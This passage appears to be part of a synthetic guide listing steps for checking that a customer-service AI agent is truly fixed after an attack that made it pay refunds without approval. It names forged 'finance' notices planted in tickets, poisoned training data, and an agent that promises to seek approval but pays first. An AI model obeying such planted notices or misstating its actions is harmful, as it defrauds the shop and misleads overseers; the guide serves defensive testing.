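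5. **Audit the weights.** A colleague confirms which checkpoint the training started from and searches the later datasets for payments without an approval number. If the shop kept a full training log, the colleague can also repeat the run and compare the weights.
6. **Run 300 different small refunds.** She gives them to both the repaired agent and the twin. No unapproved payments from the repaired agent would support the claim in step 1. If there are some, she compares the two rates before looking for more residue.
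7. **Probe near the original attack.** She tries notices from "finance" inside tickets, amounts just below and above $500, and requests spread over several turns. She also tests discounts and address changes. If the twin fails on a new forgery too, the agent needs better protection against forged notices.
8. **Read the actions.** She checks the actual tool calls and their order, because the agent may promise to ask for approval and then pay before the manager answers.
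9. **Add the specialised tests if she used unlearning.** In that case no clean training run stands behind the weights, so she also compares the agent's relearning speed with the twin's and tests the compressed version.
10. **Repeat the probes later.** Some faults recurred when repaired agents used their memory again, so she runs steps 6 and 7 once more after the agent has written new memories, and again after the next fine-tuning.
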